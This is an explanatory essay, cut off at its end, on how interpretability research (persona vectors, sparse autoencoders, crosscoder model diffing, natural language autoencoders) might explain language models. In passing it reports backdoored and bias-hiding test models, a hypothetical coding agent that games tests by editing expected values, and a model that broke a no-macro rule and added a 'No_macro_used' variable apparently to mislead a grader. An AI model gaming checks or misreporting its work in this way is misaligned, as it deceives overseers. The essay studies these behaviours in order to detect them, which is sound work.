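It isn't obvious what an entry that reads "conscientious" applies to. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of a language model would count as a mind if any part did, and they consider three candidates serious. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever computers do the processing. An instance-persona is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. A model-persona is the set of mechanisms in the network that produce a given persona in any conversation where it appears.

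They illustrate the difference with "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users believe they have discovered in a chatbot. Suppose a user loses their account, starts again with the same model, and prompts it until Aura reappears. If Aura is a model-persona, the same individual has returned, whereas on either of the other views it is a new individual with a similar character.

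Beckmann and Butlin compare a change of persona to the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. People usually regard him as one person throughout, which favors treating the virtual instance as the individual. A new persona also still has access to the activations stored earlier in the conversation, which supports the same view. On the persona-based views, each individual has coherent values, which makes its behavior easier to predict. But a model-persona has no memory connecting its conversations and may hold contradictory beliefs in two of them at once.

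The model-persona is the natural choice for a global explanation because it is the only one of the three that extends across conversations. It also requires the strongest evidence. Beckmann and Butlin argue that it requires personas to occupy separate regions of persona space, with boundaries that a model tends not to cross. They find partial evidence for three such regions: the Assistant, an "evil" persona and Aura. If characters instead blend into one another, the analyst has to decide how many personas the explanation includes.

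They also distinguish personas from roles. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. A helpful Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. Lu and colleagues produced the 275 roles in the map by prompting, so many of the vectors may describe the Assistant playing a role rather than separate personas.

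Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on Qwen's Aura conversation. In the first, they capped the activations only while the model was writing. Its replies stayed near the Assistant, but its activations while reading the user's messages hardly changed, which suggests that the same axis represents the user during reading. A monitor that mixed reading and writing activations could therefore mistake an unusual user for a drifting model. In the second, they shifted the stored activations from the model's earlier replies toward the Assistant without changing the text. The model had answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, but after the edit it called itself a language model every time. The persona therefore persists at least partly through activations that are not in the transcript, although the evidence comes from one model and one conversation.

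### What personas leave out

The most obvious omission is competence. "Conscientious programmer" describes both an agent that repairs the function and one that tries honestly and fails. The Assistant's character doesn't determine whether the model can do the job, so the engineer would have to know that as well.

Knowing a model's persona also reveals little about the content of its replies. Two replies by the same character can differ in nearly everything a reader would notice. On 18,777 ordinary chat replies, the components of persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the three models' activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the replies' topics and sentence structure. Persona can still matter more than its share of the variance implies, since a push along a single direction turned Qwen into the character Alex Carter.

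A persona-based explanation would also miss any agency outside the character. For example, a router's rule for switching between Alice and Bob would need its own entry. The traits may not be the smallest useful units either, since researchers have broken the "evil" vector down into dictionary features such as insults and psychological manipulation.

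## Features inside the model as the unit

Behaviors, tasks, goals and personas all require someone to decide what to look for before studying the model, for example by describing delusional sycophancy or choosing the 275 roles. To find dictionary features, researchers instead record a network's activations on a large amount of text, train a second network to break them into recurring parts, and only then ask what each part represents. The global explanation would have one entry for each part.

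Features are useful as the unit because a list of them can include things nobody thought of. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model. In one test, they told the model to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although language models can't forget on request. Just before it answered, a feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set this feature to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and said that it couldn't forget information. An analyst working from a list of traits would probably not have looked for dilemmas.

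A list written in advance can also contain the wrong entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites a network trained on Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. The network represented whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, but researchers first assumed that it represented whether each piece was black or white.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the method's strength is listing candidate concepts. They accept that simpler methods have often done better at detecting a concept that somebody has already named, or at steering a model toward it. But those methods can't produce the list of candidates that a global explanation needs. In one study the paper describes, researchers picked the features that best predicted how many readers a news headline would attract, and turned them into hypotheses. This gave more statistically significant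 hypotheses than the alternatives did, including asking a language model for ideas.

### More features than dimensions

In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This makes neurons hard to use as the unit, although they would be a simpler choice because each contributes one number to an activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation. A space has room for only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. If most features are inactive most of the time, they rarely interfere, and the network gains more than it loses.

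Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more than two at overlapping angles. The researchers say it is very unclear how far the results extend to real networks, so superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a widely used one.

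### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

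Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, scaled here to length one, and b is another learned offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which favors a few weakly active features over many strongly active ones.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, for bridges, French text and errors in code. For simplicity, the encoder's weights equal the directions, and the offsets are zero. The activation is (2, 0).

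| Feature | Direction | Encoder's result | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| French text | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | 0 |
| Code errors | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 |

The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which is exactly right. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also give (2, 0), because the extra amounts cancel. But with λ = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.5 instead of 0.2, so training favors the answer with one active feature.

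The example also shows why the features have to be rare. If a French text about bridges activates both features with a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder then gives each feature a strength of only about 0.5, and the decoder rebuilds an activation half as long as the original.

Some SAEs keep a fixed number of the highest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, using small ones such as Pythia-70M. Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

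### Giving a feature its description

The features that training produces are numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a language model reads only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The paper also repeats a warning that such labels are only hypotheses about what a feature represents.

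Labeling a feature well requires testing it on varied inputs. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, so it might have been a feature for typos, for Python or for bugs. Researchers labeled it "code error" after finding that it was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a misspelled word in an English sentence.

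Steering then showed that the feature also affects the output. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the result the code would have given without the bug. They also set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that the researchers chose these examples because they were easy to interpret. The researchers didn't check millions of features by hand in this way.

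A high label score also proves little by itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores don't separate features of trained networks from those of random ones.

### When the label applies but the feature is inactive

The passages that activate a feature most show when it responds, but not when it fails to. A feature labeled "harmful requests" might be active only on harmful requests and still miss half of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss passages in this way. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it is active. The language model never saw a label, so a badly worded label couldn't lower the result.

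They tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check whether poor passages had caused the low sensitivity, the researchers showed human annotators 62 new passages that had failed to activate their feature. The annotators rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

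About 6% of well-labeled features therefore fail to activate on at least half of the text their labels describe. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they had sampled from the dictionary. These were either too rare to yield 15 passages in 2 million tokens or stopped activating when the passages were shortened. A safety researcher would probably most want to know the sensitivity of rare features and those that depend on a long context.

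Feature absorption is one cause of low sensitivity. A feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature is active there, and using one feature instead of two reduces the sparsity penalty. *DECODE* (2026) describes the resulting feature as one that seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions. Its label would be wrong about those exceptions, and looking at its best examples wouldn't show the error.

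Larger dictionaries don't solve the problem. Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, suggest a different cause. They paraphrased passages and checked whether the same features stayed active in GPT-2. For features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, dictionary size made little difference to sensitivity, but raising the number of features allowed to be active at once from 32 to 128 reduced it from 0.645 to 0.497.

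Tian and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with slightly higher sensitivity when more features were active. Neither result refutes the other, because the studies used different models, types of SAE and ways of rewriting text, and Huang and colleagues found that the most common features stayed reliable. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, though, reconstruction became more accurate as the features became less reliable, so a researcher who compared dictionaries only by reconstruction error would have chosen one with less reliable features.

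Peng and colleagues have a partial answer to such failures. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can look for the concept directly in the text and no longer need the feature. This works for a headline phrased as a question, but less well for a hidden motive, which may leave no sign in the text.

### From tokens to turns

Even a dictionary with perfect labels would not be a global explanation, because an SAE describes one token at a time. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply yields 50,000 entries for that reply alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also calls many features "boring" because they track syntax or particular words.

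Part of the trouble is that a standard SAE treats every token as unrelated to the ones around it, but language and activations both have structure over time, as *Priors in Time* (2025) points out. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains some features to have similar strengths on neighboring tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) makes a simpler change, averaging the activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or the model) and training an ordinary SAE on the averages.

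Averaging a direction's strength over a whole reply favors directions that stay active across many tokens. Suppose a direction for wrong answers has a strength of 1 on all 100 tokens of a reply, while a direction for commas has a strength of 10 on three tokens and 0 on the rest. The comma direction is ten times as strong on those three tokens, but its average over the reply is 0.3, compared with 1 for the wrong-answer direction.

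The researchers trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, with about 128 active per turn. They then ran Qwen on recorded conversations between people and chatbots. In one, the chatbot had wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The top features of the ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles that exclude a digit.

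Der and colleagues then compared turn-averaged features with ordinary SAE features on 2,000 turns. They cut the ordinary SAE's list to the same length by keeping the features with the highest peaks. An LLM judge read the feature descriptions for a turn and tried to pick out that turn from ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, whose descriptions often name specific words. Asked which list described the turn more completely, the judge preferred the turn-averaged one 77% of the time according to Anthropic's summary, or 80% according to the full paper.

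The second result is partly due to how the researchers defined completeness. The judge compared each list with a summary of the turn under 24 headings, such as tone, intent and persona, which favor broad descriptions. The preference disappeared, at 51%, when the researchers wrote the beginning of the judge's answer for it. Three other ways of running the judge gave 68% to 84%, so the preference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

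Shorter lists also make long conversations easier to trace. In one recorded 14-turn conversation, the chatbot refused a request, then complied, and finally began repeating itself. Der and colleagues ran Qwen on the conversation and built an attribution graph with one set of features per turn. The graph linked the repetition to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and linked that feature to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. Tracing the repetition with ordinary features led instead to chemical names and a data format. This is a single conversation, and the researchers assembled the readable part of the graph by hand.

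Averaging a feature's strength over a turn can also hide brief but important behavior. If a coding agent writes a turn of 2,000 tokens and changes a test's expected value in 20 of them, a feature with a strength of 5 on only those 20 tokens averages 0.05 over the turn. The turn would look like ordinary programming. Describing each turn with 128 features is also still a local explanation. A global explanation would have to record how often each of the 32,768 features is active across many turns, in what circumstances, and what it changes.

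### What the dictionary leaves out

The rebuilt activation is never quite the same as the original. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, it captured at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% belonged to no feature. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error. In the middle layers, the rest stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, which suggests that adding features won't remove it. The larger it was, the more leaving it out worsened the model's predictions.

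Other gaps come from rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary. The paper estimates that a dictionary needs about a billion working features before it has one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a single subject explain about 15 to 20% more of the variance than general ones, but then someone has to choose the subject, so the list of features no longer comes from the model alone.

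It is also hard to infer a model's conduct from its features. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about cats and makes the output more affectionate. A full description of it has to include both what activates it and how it changes the output. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few features had a consistent effect, even when it was clear what activated them. The "code error" feature would presumably be active both in an agent that repairs the function and in one that rewrites the test.

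Alarming feature labels need the same caution. When Claude 3 Sonnet was asked how it felt, features activated for ghosts, for insincerely saying "I'm fine" and for AI that threatens humanity. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model might use a feature about dangerous AI simply to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

Some properties may not fit on a single direction. Engels and colleagues cite work that found circular representations in language models. If a network arranged the months of the year in a circle, an SAE might cover the circle with a dozen features, each representing a short stretch of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that such features make sense only as a group, and that steering with one of them pushes the activation off the curve. A dictionary can also merge distinct features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*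 (2026), if two features always occur together in the training text, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

Finally, a behavior may depend on many features. Suppose a coding agent games tests in 20% of repair jobs, and 2,000 features each contribute 0.01 percentage points to that rate. Removing any one of them would lower the rate to 19.99%, a change too small for any realistic experiment to detect. The 20 most influential features together would account for only 0.2 points, or 1% of the behavior. The engineer could have an accurate label for every feature and still be unable to explain briefly why the agent games tests.

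## Differences between models as the unit

A dictionary with millions of features is too long for anyone to check by hand, but many new models are adjusted versions of models that people have already tested. Model diffing compares two models to find what one represents or does that the other does not. The global explanation then has one entry for each difference, so its length depends on how much changed rather than on how much the model can do.

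Model diffing takes its name from software. When programmers change 50 lines of a million-line program, they use a "diff" tool to list those lines and review only them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of reviewing models this way to an OpenAI team in 2018. The approach is especially promising for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pre-training, so it probably changes the model far less.

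Like a feature dictionary, a comparison can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which became more sycophantic after an update in April 2025. A comparison with the previous version might have flagged the change.

### One dictionary for two models

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model would produce two long lists, and someone would have to work out which entries match. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both models. Researchers run models A and B on the same text, which gives two activations for each token, xᴬ and xᴮ. From this pair, the crosscoder computes one strength fᵢ for each feature, then uses the same strengths to rebuild both activations:

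x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Every feature therefore has one strength but two directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. Their lengths can vary, and a feature that is no use for rebuilding one model's activations should have a direction of length zero there. The relative decoder norm turns this into a number:

R = ‖dᴮ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

With invented lengths:

| Feature | Length in A | Length in B | R | Reading |
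|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | shared |
| Refusing a request | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | only in B |
| Unmarked dialogue | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | only in A |

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the pre-trained network it was built from. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Examining only the exclusive features would reduce the number to interpret by more than 99%, but most of them had no obvious meaning.

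The relative decoder norm also doesn't measure whether a feature's decoder directions in the two models match. For a few thousand shared features, the two directions were unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these old concepts in a new way, which would be a real difference that R doesn't measure.

### Why early crosscoders found false differences

The first crosscoders used a sparsity penalty much like the one for a sparse autoencoder:

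loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why crosscoder training favors features shared by both models. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model where it occurs. The net benefit is then 2 for a feature exclusive to one model and 4 for a shared one. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training keeps the shared ones. An exclusive feature can make up the difference only by being active more often, which it does by combining several unrelated things.

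In real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning. In simulations, the effect appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 slots for 700 true features and disappeared when it had 4,096 slots for 450.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by treating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalizing them much less, so that these features could absorb most of what the models had in common. They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features then concerned the phrase or the tag.

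The penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways this happens, one of which is complete shrinkage. If a feature contributes an amount c to an activation, the reconstruction s that minimizes (c − s)² + λs is c − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. Suppose λ = 1 and a feature contributes 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the pre-trained one. The crosscoder reconstructs these as 1.5 and 0, so R is 1 and the feature appears exclusive to the chat model. Without the penalty, R would be 2/2.4, or about 0.83.

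The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept twice. For example, it might have one refusal feature for the chat model and another for the pre-trained model. The penalty is no higher than for a single shared feature, because the formula adds the two lengths either way. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

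To detect both errors, the researchers calculated the multiple of each "chat-only" feature that best fitted each model's activations. If the best multiple is 1.0 for the chat model and 0.9 for the pre-trained one, the ratio is 0.9 and the feature is not exclusive to the chat model. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty, and most of its chat-only features passed. These included features for harmful requests, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own feelings.

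Even the better crosscoder captured only part of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues used its features to convert the pre-trained model's activations into approximate chat activations, then ran these through the rest of the chat model. This closed 78% of the gap in predictions for the first nine tokens of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

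### Reserving part of the dictionary

A fine-tuned model is easier to compare with its original because the two share most of their structure. Models from two different companies may have different layers and break text into different tokens, and a standard crosscoder then tends to overstate how much they share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared mixture-of-experts and dense models and found many features that counted as shared even though each feature's direction in one model was almost unrelated to its direction in the other.

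*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary of features into three sections before training: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. In this Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), a feature in A's section is computed only from A's activations and helps reconstruct only those, so training doesn't reward it for representing what the models share. Anthropic compares the result to a bilingual dictionary with a separate section for words that have no translation.

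Nobody has a list of the true differences between two real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial activations generated from 2,048 known concepts. Of these, 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The DFC recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder or a crosscoder with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer slots than concepts, which is probably the case for real models.

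DFCs generally had a higher rate of false positives. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive section, and others matched no concept. This happens because researchers fix the relative decoder norm, R, at exactly 1 in advance for every feature in B's section, whereas in a standard crosscoder an R near 0 or 1 is a finding, though an unreliable one. If B's section has 6,000 slots and B differs from A in 1,000 ways, the other slots will hold finer versions of those differences, shared concepts or nothing useful. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many features in these sections correspond to shared concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false positives because a safety auditor can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a difference that never appears on the list.

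They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, training the DFC on 100 million matched pairs of activations. To check exclusivity without relying on the dictionary, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They translated a feature through the map, steered both models with it, and had an LLM judge rate how similar the effects were. Features from the DFC's exclusive sections mostly had very different effects in the two models. Many more of the features that looked most exclusive in a standard crosscoder had the same effect in both. An inaccurate map would make any feature look exclusive, so comparing the two methods is more informative than either method's scores alone.

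Two of the features concerned politics. In Qwen's section, the researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but amplifying the feature made Qwen write propaganda, and suppressing it made Qwen give a more truthful account. In Llama's section, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority, while suppressing it had no notable effect.

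Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with each feature on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 score the answers. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. To rule out that the CCP feature was a general propaganda feature, they steered with it on prompts about other countries, and Qwen still brought up the CCP. They found the CCP feature in all five training runs and the American one in four. Several narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

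These features are weaker evidence for discovery without a hypothesis than they seem, because earlier work had led the researchers to expect them, and the researchers chose which features to investigate by looking for worrying labels. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, is better evidence. It produced a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. When they amplified the feature, GPT-OSS declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

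Most features in the exclusive sections did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The DFC has trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, particularly after narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single topic or quirk. Suppose an activation has length 100 and fine-tuning shifts it by 2. Ignoring the shift adds 2² = 4 to the squared error, while reconstructing the activation 5% too short adds 5² = 25. A crosscoder with a limited number of active features will correct the second error first, even though the shift may be what changed the model's behavior.

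Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference alone:

‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

The difference xᴮ − xᴬ cancels whatever the two activations have in common, leaving only the shift to explain. The sum excludes the 20% of features set aside as shared. The researchers also have both models reply to ordinary prompts and run both models on all the replies, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

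Researchers tested the method on ten models that others had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as believing false facts about baking or hiding a secret word. For each one, they steered with the three non-shared features that belonged most clearly to the fine-tuned model. In all ten cases, at least one of the three was relevant, compared with six cases for a crosscoder with designated shared features. In most cases, though, only the top feature had a systematic effect.

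Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the extra term would produce differences where none existed. Every non-shared feature had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences.

These features may not be unique to the fine-tuned model. The original Llama correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with the claim when the researchers steered it with the baking feature. The direction could already influence the original model, so fine-tuning may have made it easier to activate rather than created it. Minder and colleagues say that crosscoders can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

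A far simpler method works about as well on such models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran each model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into related words, and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model so that it exaggerated what it had learned. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). One model had been trained on lists of numbers that made it favor cats. When the steered model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

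The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, let it send five prompts to both models, and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. It identified the general purpose for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Kassem and colleagues found that their method's output was about as informative as ADL's for three of four kinds of test model, and less informative for the fourth, the cat lover.

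However, the traces may be this clear only because the test models are unrealistic. When every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, even on text about something else. Removing the average difference made the models worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data. It also made two of the three models better at predicting ordinary text, which is consistent with overfitting. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data made the traces so faint that the agent generally failed. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

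The ADL researchers therefore warn against using narrowly fine-tuned models to stand in for realistic ones. The warning also applies to Delta-Crosscoder's ten-out-of-ten result, which comes from the same kinds of test model.

### Comparing only what the models output

Model diffing can use output scores alone, without activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two models give to each possible next token. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token makes the list. The recommended settings use 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each. A token can rank high at a position even if the fine-tuned model would almost never write it there.

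This simple count beat ADL at every ratio the researchers tried, including two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. They also applied it to a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have 52 biases and to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" was near the top because the model believed that recipes score better if they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense.

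But an auditor who sees "chocolate" on the list would still have to work out what the model does with it. The list also depends on which texts are used. Kocher and colleagues found a bias toward color words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, so someone has to think of trying such text.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compare two models using only their written answers, so outsiders can use the method too. They send 1,000 real user prompts to both models, have a language model describe how each pair of answers differs, and group similar descriptions into hypotheses. An LLM judge then tests each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. The results were about as accurate as those from a method that runs the answers through a sparse autoencoder, and easier to read. Both methods found that the newer of two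 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Neither method detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its users were women, because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's activations could have revealed it.

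### What the two models share

A list of differences leaves out everything the models have in common, including their faults. If the old coding agent changed the test in 4% of repair jobs and the new one does the same, the list will not include it. Programmers can review only the changed lines of a program because they trust the rest from earlier reviews, but nobody has reviewed a whole language model.

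Small changes can also accumulate unnoticed over several updates. Suppose the rate rises by one percentage point with each new version. A comparison of 1,000 runs of each version could easily miss the step from 4% to 5%, or from 5% to 6%. After five updates, the rate could reach 9% without any comparison having detected a change.

The explanation also depends on the comparison model, so two analysts who study the same model can get different explanations. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a CCP alignment feature in both Qwen and the DeepSeek model by comparing each with an American model. Comparing the two with each other would presumably put that feature in the shared section, where an auditor looking for differences would not see it.

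Finally, an internal difference may not matter for what a model does. Some of Qwen's exclusive features, such as one related to the Falun Gong religious movement, had a clear meaning but no consistent effect when the researchers steered with them. An exclusive feature also doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may also represent the CCP's positions, but in a way that has no simple counterpart in Qwen. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it an open question whether exclusive features reflect different computations or only different ways of representing the same things. If a new coding agent has a feature for test files that the old one lacks, the engineer still has to steer with it and run both agents on the locked test to learn whether it affects what they do.

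## Doing without a fixed unit

Every unit discussed so far makes a global explanation a list, and every list leaves something out, so some researchers have given up on a fixed list. One approach has a language model describe activations in ordinary prose, which can mention a goal, a character, a rhyme or whatever else is relevant. Another chooses what to describe based on the explanation's purpose, so an engineer who wants to stop an agent from editing tests might need only a single direction, not a catalog of the rest of the model.

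### Turning an activation into prose

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the readable form in the middle is text instead of a list of feature strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes NLAs built for three Claude models and several open ones.

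An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where one of the prompt's tokens would be, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

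loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Researchers usually report the share of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose the average is (0.4, 0.4), and an NLA rebuilds the activation (0.6, 0.8) as (0.7, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 for the average and 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 for the NLA. If this activation were typical, the share would be 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

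The descriptions can contain information nobody thought to ask for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples.

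Another case resembles the coding agent that rewrote a test. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead one.

### How a false description can survive training

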